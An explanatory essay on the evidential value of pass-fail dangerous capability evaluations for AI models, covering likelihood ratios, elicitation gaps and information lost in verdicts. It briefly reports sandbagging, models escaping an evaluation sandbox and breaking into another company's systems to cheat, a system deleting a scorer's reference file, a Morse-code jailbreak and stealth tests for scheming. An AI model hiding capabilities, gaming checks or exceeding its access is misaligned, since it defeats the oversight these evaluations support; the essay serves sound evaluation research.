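# How much information pass-fail dangerous capability evaluations provide

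## What a threshold test is and how its result counts as evidence

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks on its own. Developers run these tests before they release a new model, and often during training. They usually compare the outcome with a threshold, a preset level of capability at which the developer says it will add safeguards or stop. Outsiders often learn only whether the model has reached the threshold.

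A company's own staff know the model best and have the deepest access to it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early statement of the idea, called for outside researchers and independent auditors to test models as well. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute now do so. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the systemic risks those models pose (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*).

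Developers use the results to help decide whether to start or pause a training run, whether to release a model and with what restrictions, and how tightly to guard its weights (the learned numbers that make it up). Many have set out these decisions in advance in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that ties safeguards to their models' capabilities or risks. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

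### One test from scenario to verdict

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) works through the design of one test for an official who must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system. The official fears that software developers with no security training could use it to attack critical infrastructure. Gekker and colleagues narrow this to insiders, people who already work at the power station or water company. An insider can already program and knows the site, so a model that helps with either adds little danger. But the insider lacks skill at lateral movement, which means getting from one machine in a network to more important ones. A model therefore reaches their threshold if, in 10% of attempts, it can write code that moves laterally and does damage, for instance by wiping a server. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*,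 a primer from a Washington think tank, likewise recommends that testers specify the harmful outcome, the actor, what that actor already has, and the bottleneck that the model would remove.

The testers cannot attack a real power station, so they need a proxy task, a stand-in they can run safely. Suppose they build an isolated copy of a small company network for it. Some proxies resemble the harmful act much less. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen, since no one can let an amateur try to build the weapon. When the concern is that a model could help people cause harm, testers may instead measure uplift, which is how much better people perform with access to the model than without it.

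The next step is elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) that testers use to draw out what the model can do. In this case they give the model a command line, software that feeds the results of each command back to it, and a generous limit on computing. A more determined user might still get more out of the model, and the elicitation gap is the difference between what the test drew out and what such a user could. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic work on AI capabilities, states that a claim about a capability that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration.

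The testers then let the model attempt the whole attack 50 times, starting afresh each time. Each attempt is one trial, an independent run of the test. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, each building on the last answer, has run only one trial. The testers count an attempt as a success only if the model reaches the target server and wipes it. Under this yes-or-no rule, an attempt that fails only at the last step scores zero. The testers could instead have used a graded score, such as the number of machines the model reached.

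The testers must still choose a cut-off. Ten per cent of 50 is five, but a model with a true success rate of exactly 10% would, by chance, succeed five or more times in only about 57% of such tests. If the testers lower the cut-off to three successes, the figure rises to 89%. Statisticians call this figure the power of the test, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Developers have another reason to have the test trigger early, since they need time to prepare safeguards before a model crosses the real threshold. The Google DeepMind paper describes safety buffers that serve this purpose. If the model succeeds twice, it falls below the cut-off of three, and the official reads that the model has not reached the threshold.

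### Ability, tendency and the word "pass"

The network test measures capability, which is what the model can do when someone sets it to the task. Propensity is whether, and how often, the model will do such a thing in ordinary use. Shevlane and colleagues distinguished the two in 2023 and wanted separate evaluations for each. Where the threat is a malicious user, capability matters most, because the user supplies the intention. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions against reading too much into a capability result in other cases, since a completed task is poor evidence of when a system would attempt the task unprompted or how reliably it would succeed.

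A single event can reveal both capability and propensity. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and taken information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The break-in demonstrated a capability, and because nobody had asked for it, it was also evidence about propensity.

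A more routine error in these tests is to mistake refusal for inability. A model may know hazardous facts but decline to state them, and a user who gets around the refusals can still obtain those facts. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such tests, therefore measures knowledge and refusal separately and does not add them together. For the same reason, developers keep versions of their models with reduced safety restrictions purely for testing, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

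Sources use "pass" in opposite senses. The Frontier Model Forum writes that a model might fail an assessment today and pass it later with better tools, where passing means showing the dangerous capability. Kaur uses "passing" to mean the reverse, as evidence of a safety property. The Google DeepMind paper uses "pass condition" for being a safety buffer away from the threshold, which a reader could take either way. The medical terms "positive" and "negative" avoid this problem. A positive result means that the model showed the capability at the tested level, and a negative result means that it did not.

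### From a result to a probability

How far the official's negative result should move a reasonable person depends on how often the test is wrong in each direction. Here, a "dangerous" model has the capability at the threshold level, and a "safe" model does not. For example, the whole test procedure, including its flaws and the effects of chance, might flag 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones.

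The calculation uses odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The prior odds express what someone believed before the test, and the posterior odds express what they should believe after it. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by the probability of the same result if the model is safe.

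posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a positive result is 0.80 / 0.10 = 8. Starting from even odds, a positive result raises the odds of danger to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. The ratio for a negative result is 0.20 / 0.90, or about 0.22, which lowers even odds to 2 to 9, a probability of 18%. The same two ratios apply to any starting odds.

| Probability of danger before the test | After a positive | After a negative |
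|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 18% |
| 20% | 67% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% |

The bottom row's prior of 5% means that 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. The test flags 40 of those 50, but it also flags 95 of the 950 safe ones, so fewer than a third of the flagged models are dangerous. Among the 865 models with a negative result, ten are dangerous, which gives the 1.2%. That figure is low mostly because the prior was already low. The prior needs its own support, such as evidence that the model is weaker than an earlier one already judged safe, and the 1.2% is unreliable if that evidence is poor.

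The strength of a result can be compared without a prior by measuring it in bits of evidence, the absolute value of the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. One bit doubles or halves the odds. The positive in the example carries 3 bits and the negative about 2.2. (The average information from a test whose result is still unknown is a different quantity, mutual information.) Kaur gives the example of a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, where a negative carries 3.17 bits. Halving the share of dangerous models that the test misses, from 20% to 10%, adds exactly one bit to a negative result. A high success rate against dangerous models is not evidence by itself, because if a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result carries no evidence.

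Whether 2.2 bits are enough depends on how bad each kind of error would be. A missed capability can lead to a dangerous release, while an over-strict test can needlessly hold back a useful model and, as Gekker and colleagues add, reduce trust in the next warning. Under Kaur's decision rule, someone who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should release only when the odds of danger are 1 to 100 or lower. The example test's 2.2 bits don't lower even odds nearly that far, and they lower the odds from the 5% prior only to about 1 to 86, which narrowly misses the limit.

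The 80% and 10% figures are the weak point of this arithmetic. To estimate the 80%, testers need positive controls, which are models known to have the capability, so that they can check how often the test detects it. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them. The 10% is even harder to estimate because it requires models that someone has good reason to call safe.

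*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. The reviewers reasoned in terms of likelihoods but reported no ratios, because they judged the inputs highly subjective and the pieces of evidence too entangled. Instead, they graded the model's poor results on stealth tasks as "moderate" support for the claim that it lacked top human-level stealth on those tasks, and only "weak" support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. Their caution about precision seems right, but the logic of likelihood ratios still applies, since a ratio always belongs to a particular claim, and a given negative result supports a broader claim less.

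### Why a positive and a negative are unequal

If a model has demonstrated a capability, it has that capability, however often it fails later. The two successes in the network test were too few for a positive result, but they show that the model can sometimes complete the attack. A positive result can still mislead testers about the threat, because the solution may have been in the training data, the model may have found a shortcut, or the proxy may be easier than the real act. As an example of a shortcut, Gekker and colleagues cite a system that earned a nearly perfect score on a debugging task by deleting the file against which the scorer compared its output. But testers can usually tell which of these explanations applies by reading the record of a success.

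A failure leaves much less to inspect. When a test comes back negative, at least five explanations are open:

- The model lacks the capability.
- The testers made too few tries. A run of failures only sets an upper bound on the success rate, the highest rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence.
- The elicitation was weak.
- The model concealed what it could do. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging, and Bengio and colleagues report that experiments have produced it.
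- The task was the wrong one, and the model could contribute to the harm by a route that nobody tested.

Only the first is reassuring. In the worked example, the other four together account for the 20% of dangerous models that the test misses. They also limit how much evidence repeating the test adds. If the errors were independent, two negatives from the example test would lower the probability that a model is dangerous from 50% to under 5%. But if the first negative came from a badly chosen task, running the same task again will produce another negative for the same reason, and the probability should stay close to 18%.

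A negative result can be stronger evidence than a positive one. Mougan and colleagues describe a cybersecurity test, HonestCyberEval, that gives the model the segments of code in which the testers have planted flaws. A real attacker gets no such help, so success is only a weak signal of risk, whereas a model that clearly fails with so much assistance is unlikely to succeed without it. If, to use invented numbers, such a test flags 99% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones, a positive raises the probability of danger from 50% to just 62%, while a negative lowers it to 2.4%. Failing an easy test is therefore strong evidence that a model is not dangerous, provided that the model was trying and the task was a necessary step toward the harm.

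The four unwelcome explanations are not in themselves evidence of danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a similar point about gaps in testing generally, which create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden capability exists. In the example, the four explanations are why the official's probability falls from 50% to 18% and no lower.

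## Three views of what threshold tests can show

People who design and use these tests disagree about how reassuring a negative result should be, since a model can fail for reasons other than lacking the capability. Some think that a test can be easy enough, and its cut-off cautious enough, that failing it justifies releasing the model. Others think that tests can only establish the minimum a model can do, so a negative result cannot justify release. A third group finds the tests informative but thinks that developers discard much of the information by reducing it to a single verdict.

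### Failing an easier task as grounds for release

The case for release relies on a model's failure on an easy test being strong evidence that it lacks the dangerous capability. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, applies this reasoning to commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay if necessary". To define X precisely, Karnofsky proposes pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. In one example, the model guides an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon.

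A limit eval is slow and expensive, so it serves mainly as a backstop. Developers can routinely use cheaper tests of skills that the limit eval requires, since a model that does badly on one of these would probably fail the limit eval too. This works even when the danger threshold is vague. For example, models that did badly on the easy tests of 2024 were far below the threshold under almost any interpretation of it.

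*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses the same reasoning in a safety case about cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. The developer starts with the least demanding ways the model could cause unacceptable harm, because a model that cannot enable those is unlikely to enable anything harder. For instance, the model might raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, such as finding a string of text hidden in a computer system, and measures how well people at each skill level do on them unaided. Finally, the developer shows that a non-expert using the model still scores below an unaided apprentice.

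Outsiders may later find better ways to use the model, and a hostile state may have training data that the testers lack. Goemans and colleagues propose a conservative cut-off to address both worries, so that the model could improve somewhat after release and still fall short of a dangerous level. They also list "defeaters", ways the argument could fail. For example, a developer eager to release might pick tasks on which its model does badly.

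Kaur accepts that critics have found real faults in safety benchmarks but argues, on statistical grounds, that these faults do not make benchmarks close to worthless. If an unsafe model would misbehave fairly often, say on one prompt in a hundred, it would be unlikely to give a few hundred clean responses in a row, so that result is strong evidence against such misbehaviour. No benchmark of practical size can provide similarly strong evidence about very rare behaviour. Kaur compares this with medicine, which responded to disasters such as thalidomide by demanding trials with enough statistical power to support their claims, rather than by dismissing trials as uninformative.

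The argument fails if the harm does not require the capability that the model lacks. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on the premise that a misaligned model would need top human-level stealth to cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* proposes two main counterexamples. In the first, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024 without any stealth, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The second, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, falls below the paper's own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike accident shows that ordinary checks can let a ruinous change through, though it does not prove that a deliberate attack would succeed.

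### Why success on the same tests proves little

A test that is easier than the real task gives a clear result only when the model fails. A model that fails a written virology exam is unlikely to be much use to a novice trying to make a virus. If it passes, it has shown only that it knows facts, so the testers check whether it can work out why a laboratory procedure went wrong. Even if it can, a novice might not think to ask it the right questions, or might lack the manual skill to follow its advice, so the testers need a trial in a real laboratory. At each stage, failure reassures people, while success leads the testers to build a harder test. A developer could run out of tests without ever getting a result that persuades anyone to accept a costly delay.

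Models can improve quickly on such tests. Lab-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, appeared in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*.

Karnofsky's limit evals are meant to end the move to ever harder tests. A model that did well on one might still lack the dangerous capability, but there would be no practical way left to find out, so the developer should assume a strong possibility of danger and add the costly safeguards. People would need to agree on the test beforehand, because afterwards someone can always name a step it left out.

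In 2025, Anthropic could not clearly rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons of mass destruction, so it added safeguards as a precaution, as Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* recounts. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, but again added protections. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on that decision, points out that a developer needs evidence covering nearly the whole path to a weapon to declare such a threshold crossed, whereas one missing or uncertain step is enough to declare it not crossed.

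### A floor under capability but no ceiling

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argue that failing a test is not strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. In their view, a success proves that the model can do at least that much, but a failure shows only that the prompting, tools and training used did not draw the capability out. They add that nobody has a principled way to tell whether a better set-up exists.

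Their main example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (flaws that let an attacker write data past the space a program has set aside) in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Any cut-off between 5% and 71% would have produced opposite verdicts on the same model. Testing the component skills separately does not solve the problem either. A model that narrowly fails each test may look safe, yet it could learn what it lacks from material in a user's prompt.

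Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse, where testers need to find only everything an attacker could get a model to do, not everything it could do. Testers can have advantages over attackers, such as access to versions of the model without safety training and the ability to fine-tune it for the dangerous task. But these advantages disappear if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, and testers may not match a nation state in any case. Barnett and Thiergart consider such an assessment possible in principle but think current tests fall well short of it. They see no equivalent standard for a misaligned model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that its testers failed to draw out.

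They extend the argument to models that do not exist yet. Developers hope to see precursor skills early enough to prepare for dangerous ones, but the gap between the two may be smaller than expected, or one improvement in training may produce both at once. Testers can look only for threats they have thought of. A language model trained partly on genetic data, for instance, might notice a biological danger that no human has considered.

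Barnett and Thiergart argue persuasively that a negative result cannot prove a ceiling on a model's capabilities. They also claim that it is not strong evidence of one, which needs more support. In likelihood ratio terms, this claim means that tests miss a large share of dangerous models. The GPT-4 Turbo case shows that a weak test can do this, but not how often a careful test does. Barnett and Thiergart also make an exception for misuse, conceding that testers who outmatch the attackers can bound what those attackers will achieve. A release decision often needs this kind of ceiling, which is relative to particular attackers.

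A milder version of their position has wide support. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part in the conference behind *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Singapore Consensus* says that current tests are "not yet sufficient" to rule out any particular dangerous ability or behaviour. For example, researchers discovered only after one model's release that it reliably gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code. The statement leaves open the possibility that tests will become sufficient, and it lists better elicitation as a research goal, whereas Barnett and Thiergart regard the limits as fundamental to any method that infers capability from observed behaviour.

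### Graded estimates weighed with other evidence

Developers often rely less on a single test than the published verdicts suggest. The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment. A relative capability assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe, and takes days. A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill whose absence holds attackers back, and can take up to a couple of weeks. A threat simulation has people or models work through much of a harmful scenario using safe substitutes, and takes too many resources to repeat for every model.

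A result of "not reached" doesn't show how far a model is from the threshold, which affects what testers do next. If a new model is well below the threshold, testers may not need to test more deeply after a modest gain over its predecessor, because even a large measurement error would not close the gap. If the model is close to the threshold, the same gain could be decisive.

The Forum therefore describes reporting results with error margins or confidence intervals, and adding extra safety margins where direct evidence is limited. It also suggests that developers may treat a result as valid for a limited time, since users keep finding better techniques after a release. On very hard tasks, partial credit can reveal progress before a model fully completes one. Even for threat simulations, the most realistic of the three, the Forum advises caution about negative results, because a study with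 few participants can miss a real effect.

*More compute, more capability*, a briefing from the UK AI Security Institute, similarly recommends reporting success as a curve against the computing budget. A model working through a long task may fail only because the testers stopped it too soon, and the institute found that larger budgets turned some failures into successes. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the score is only a lower bound. A curve that has levelled off is better evidence of a real limit, but it only partly answers Barnett and Thiergart, because a curve that is flat with one set of tools could rise again with another.

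Graded results are also easier to combine with other evidence. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks tests alongside other kinds of evidence, including theoretical arguments, with uplift studies on biological tasks at the top. A benchmark can then shift someone's estimate even if it doesn't settle the question by itself.

But a confidence interval covers only chance variation, not the possibility that a test measures the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations understate or overstate the risk, partly because testers usually assess one AI tool at a time, while a real project might combine several. Numbers can also make an assessment look more rigorous than it is. To avoid this, Goemans and colleagues define acceptable risk in words, because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical threshold.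 But they concede that the claims in their own safety case are binary, and that attaching probabilities to those claims might make the case more accurate.

### Where the views agree and where they part

All sides treat a positive result as informative, though how much real harm it implies is a separate question. Barnett and Thiergart consider it conclusive evidence that the model has the capability it showed. Karnofsky would have it trigger safeguards if the test was hard enough, and the Forum describes it as leading to precautions or further tests.

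They also agree that more trials do not fix a badly designed test. If a model answers 60% of a set of security questions correctly, Barnett and Thiergart would expect a similar score on further questions from the same set, but real attacks do not come from a question set. The Forum likewise warns that a model that cannot devise new biological threats could still contribute to a weapon in some untested way. Kaur accordingly requires enough trials, inputs that resemble real use, and results that hold beyond the particular prompts, and extra trials help with only the first of these.

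The views differ on how much the information left out of a pass-fail result matters. The Forum and AISI want to know how close a model came to the threshold and whether its score was still rising. A safety case like that of Goemans and colleagues needs only to show that the model stayed below a cautious cut-off. The views also differ on how many trials are enough. Kaur thinks a developer can calculate the number before testing begins, while Barnett and Thiergart's argument implies that no number is enough if the testers have not found the right way to use the model.

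The three views also differ on elicitation, because a conservative cut-off protects against later improvements in elicitation only if they are modest, and a jump from 5% to 71% would exceed most margins. They also disagree about whether testers can rule out sandbagging, in which a model hides its capabilities. Goemans and colleagues expected fine-tuning on successful examples to give some assurance against it, though they acknowledged that this could fail. Barnett and Thiergart object that people cannot supply examples of skills that no human has.

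The last dispute is over whether decisions should depend on preset thresholds. Karnofsky favours them because difficult safeguards need advance preparation. Barnett and Thiergart also want them, but set much more cautiously than they would need to be if tests were reliable, and they want development to halt when a model reaches one. They expect companies under commercial pressure to dismiss unwelcome results by saying the science is immature. The Forum leaves more to the judgement of designated decision-makers and gives no detailed guidance on where to set thresholds. It notes that even fixing the test plan in advance can be a mistake, since testers often discover flaws in a design only while running it. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes a compromise in which developers commit beforehand to adding safeguards at several intermediate levels, each based on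 something they can measure, such as how quickly participants in an uplift trial finish a task.

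## What is lost when a score becomes a verdict

An official who reads only that a model has not reached the threshold cannot tell whether it succeeded in two of its 50 attempts or in none, because the testers reduced the count to a verdict. A verdict can preserve most of what a test shows about whether a model is dangerous now, but very little of what it shows about how far the model is from the threshold.

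### The test as a channel

Information theory treats a test as a channel, which is anything that carries a message and sometimes garbles it. The message here is whether the model is actually dangerous or safe, and the reader receives only the reported result. Mutual information measures how much the result reduces the reader's uncertainty, averaged over every result the test might give, so it depends on the prior, unlike the bits of evidence from a single result.

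The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a yes-or-no question where "yes" has probability p, it is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is one bit at a probability of 50% and falls to zero as the answer becomes certain. Mutual information is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy after it.

The test in the earlier example flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, the reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. A positive result, which occurs 45% of the time, raises the probability of danger to 89% and leaves 0.50 bits of uncertainty. A negative result, which occurs 55% of the time, lowers the probability to 18% and leaves 0.68 bits. On average 0.60 bits remain, so the test provides about 0.40 bits of information, compared with one bit for a perfect test.

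At a prior of 5%, the same test provides only 0.09 bits. The reader starts with just 0.29 bits of uncertainty, and most results will be negatives that the reader expected. But a positive would still multiply the odds of danger by eight. Mutual information is therefore a poor guide to the value of a test whose rare positive could prevent a disaster, but it works well for comparing two reports of the same test.

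If testers derive a pass-fail verdict from a score alone, the verdict cannot contain more information about the model than the score does. This follows from a theorem called the data processing inequality. Applying a threshold to the score usually loses some information. The score summarizes the full records of the attempts, so it cannot contain more information about the model than they do.

In the network test, the cut-off was three successes in 50 attempts, so zero, one and two successes all produce the same verdict. Suppose that a dangerous model succeeds in 10% of attempts and a safe one in 2% (both figures are invented), and that chance is the only source of error. Those three results would then differ greatly as evidence of whether the model is dangerous.

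| What the official learns | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger, starting from 50% | Odds of danger, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No successes | 0.014 | 1.4% | about 1 to 1,300 |
| One success | 0.077 | 7.1% | about 1 to 250 |
| Two successes | 0.42 | 30% | about 1 to 45 |
| Only "not reached" | 0.12 | 11% | about 1 to 160 |

If a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before testing, the count provides an average of 0.65 bits about which it is, and the verdict provides 0.55, or about 84% as much. The verdict keeps most of the information because the cut-off lies between the averages expected from a safe model (one success) and a dangerous one (five). The loss matters most when a model passes with two successes, because it is nearly three times as likely to be dangerous as a model known only to have passed.

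### Why a reliable verdict reveals little about distance

The loss is much larger for someone who wants to know how far a model is from the threshold. Statisticians call the step from a continuous score to a yes or no "dichotomising", and they can calculate its cost. Suppose that a model's score varies between runs of a test in the bell-shaped pattern of a normal distribution, and that the testers know how wide the bell is. They want to estimate the mean, which is the score the model would average over many runs. Fisher information measures how precisely an observation pins down such an unknown quantity. If the testers record only whether the score cleared the cut-off, they keep this fraction of it:

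φ(z)² / [Φ(z) (1 − Φ(z))]

Here z is the distance between the mean and the cut-off, measured in standard deviations. φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z.

| Distance from mean to cut-off | Chance that a verdict matches the mean | Information about the mean that a verdict keeps | Verdicts needed to match one score |
|---|---|---|---|
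| None | a coin toss | 64% | 1.6 |
| 1 standard deviation | 84% | 44% | 2.3 |
| 2 standard deviations | 98% | 13% | 7.6 |
| 3 standard deviations | 99.9% | 1.5% | 69 |

A verdict becomes more reliable as the model moves away from the cut-off, but it gives less information about how far away the model is. When a model's mean score is three standard deviations below the cut-off, almost every run is marked "not reached". Testers would then need 69 verdicts to learn as much about the mean as a single score would tell them.

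Losing the scores matters most when capabilities are rising. Suppose that four successive models score, on average, five, four, three and two standard deviations below the cut-off. People who see only the verdicts would almost certainly read "not reached" four times. Each verdict would be correct, but they would have no way to tell that the next model, if the trend continued, would reach the cut-off in about one run in six. With the scores, they could have seen the trend by the second or third model.

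### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

A graded score can also be nearly empty, if the tasks behind it are too easy or too hard. Item response theory, which statisticians developed for school and aptitude tests, explains why. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, sets out a standard version and applies it to AI benchmarks:

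P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The symbol θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. It follows that the Fisher information about ability from one attempt is:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

An attempt at a task provides the most information about a model's capability level when the model has a 50% chance of success. At a 10% or 90% chance, an attempt provides 36% as much, and at 1% or 99% it provides 4%. If the model always succeeds or always fails, further attempts at the same task provide no more information about its level. Kang cites work that cut the cost of testing AI agents by 44–70% by using only tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70%. By the same measure, every task in that range provides at least 84% of the maximum information.

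The same theory shows why a plain percentage can mislead. In one of Kang's simulations, cybersecurity products faced different mixes of easy and hard attacks. The product that was truly second best ranked fifth by average score because it faced mostly sophisticated attacks, whereas item response theory recovered the true order. Kang generated the data from the same formula used to recover that order, so the simulation is stronger evidence that averages can mislead than that item response theory works on real benchmarks.

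Testers of dangerous capabilities have a further problem, because the tasks that best measure today's model may be far below the threshold. If they spend their effort on those tasks, they may have few that can detect a model once it has crossed. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this. They place danger on a single scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and estimate a system's danger from the most severe test it solves. That estimate is a lower bound, since the system may be capable of worse. Each stretch of the scale has a sensitivity, the rate at which the tests there detect a system that has reached that level. The chance of missing a crossing altogether is:

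P(miss) = e^(−S)

where S adds up sensitivity times length for each stretch between the threshold and the system's true level. With a sensitivity of 0.5 all the way up to 10, S is 2.5 and the tests miss 8% of crossings. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, S is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and they miss 41%. If the threshold itself lies beyond the point where testing thins out, the figure passes 80%. Putting all the tests above the threshold has its own cost, because evaluators then badly underestimate the danger of systems approaching it.

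Bova and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration. They also assume that tests never give a false positive, so their model cannot show the harm done by over-strict tests. Real dangers do not all lie on one scale, as they do in the model. Still, the calculations support placing tests both above and below a threshold, which a suite built to produce a single verdict may not do.

### Scoring by milestone and by difficulty

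Testers can keep more of the information by dividing a task into milestones and recording how far each attempt gets. In the network test, the milestones might be getting into a first machine, finding login details, reaching the target server and wiping it. Testers could then tell a model that always fails at the last step from one that never gets into the first machine.

Evaluators can also use milestones to estimate the overall success rate. If the model completes each of the four steps in 30% of the attempts that reach it, it should complete the whole attack in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%, of attempts. Fifty full attempts would probably all fail, whereas 50 attempts at each step would measure the 30% rates reasonably well.

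The multiplication is valid only if the milestones lie on the path the model takes. Suppose that in one attempt in 20 the model finds an administrator's password that opens the target server directly, and that it then wipes the server 30% of the time, as before. Its true success rate would be about 2.3%, nearly three times the estimate. The estimate can also be too high. Testers who start the model at the third step usually give it an undisturbed network, but a model that had reached that step on its own might already have set off alarms.

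Partial credit also has to be interpreted carefully. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring rubric. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the successors to those two, met the standard for an Epoch employee. Anyone who saw only that verdict would miss that the leading models could already satisfy most of a rubric. But work that scores 65% can still be unusable if it lacks something essential.

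A second method still scores each task as pass or fail but varies the difficulty. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes the steps. Testers write several tasks at each difficulty level, run each one repeatedly, and plot the success rate against the level. The curve typically starts near 100%, falls over the middle levels and ends near zero. Testers then report the level at which the curve crosses a success rate they chose in advance, such as 10%. Irregular concedes that this last step loses nuance, but defends it because decision-makers often need one number. That number still shows how far a model has progressed, which a verdict at a single level would not. It doesn't show how steep the curve is, and so how quickly the model would become unreliable on harder tasks.

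Tasks are hard to rank by difficulty. *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (Duvenaud, 2024) describes this problem for narrow tests, such as persuading someone to give $20 to charity or to believe something false. The same task can be trivial or impossible depending on the set-up, since a trusting novice is easy to mislead and an expert may be very hard to mislead. Duvenaud's team at Anthropic also tried to set thresholds as combinations of hacking, planning and social engineering skill, but concluded that they could not defend the results. A separate score for each skill does not by itself show which combinations are dangerous.

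### Time horizons and their intervals

METR, a research non-profit, orders tasks by how long they take people. A model's time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts as each task's length, or an estimate where it has no reliable time. The model attempts each task several times, and METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure.

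METR (2026) explains the next step in a note on its modelling assumptions. For each model, it fits a curve that can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 12 hours will complete 3-hour tasks 80% of the time and 108-hour tasks 10% of the time. To get a confidence interval, METR redraws families of related tasks at random, then tasks within them, then attempts, and refits the curve each time. All the raw data are binary, so the graded result comes entirely from spreading about 230 tasks over lengths from a second to more than 20 hours.

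A horizon estimate becomes less certain when a model can solve nearly all the tasks in the test. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) attributes the wide interval to the model having nearly saturated the task suite. Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks a model can solve and some it can't, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, used much longer and more open-ended tasks.

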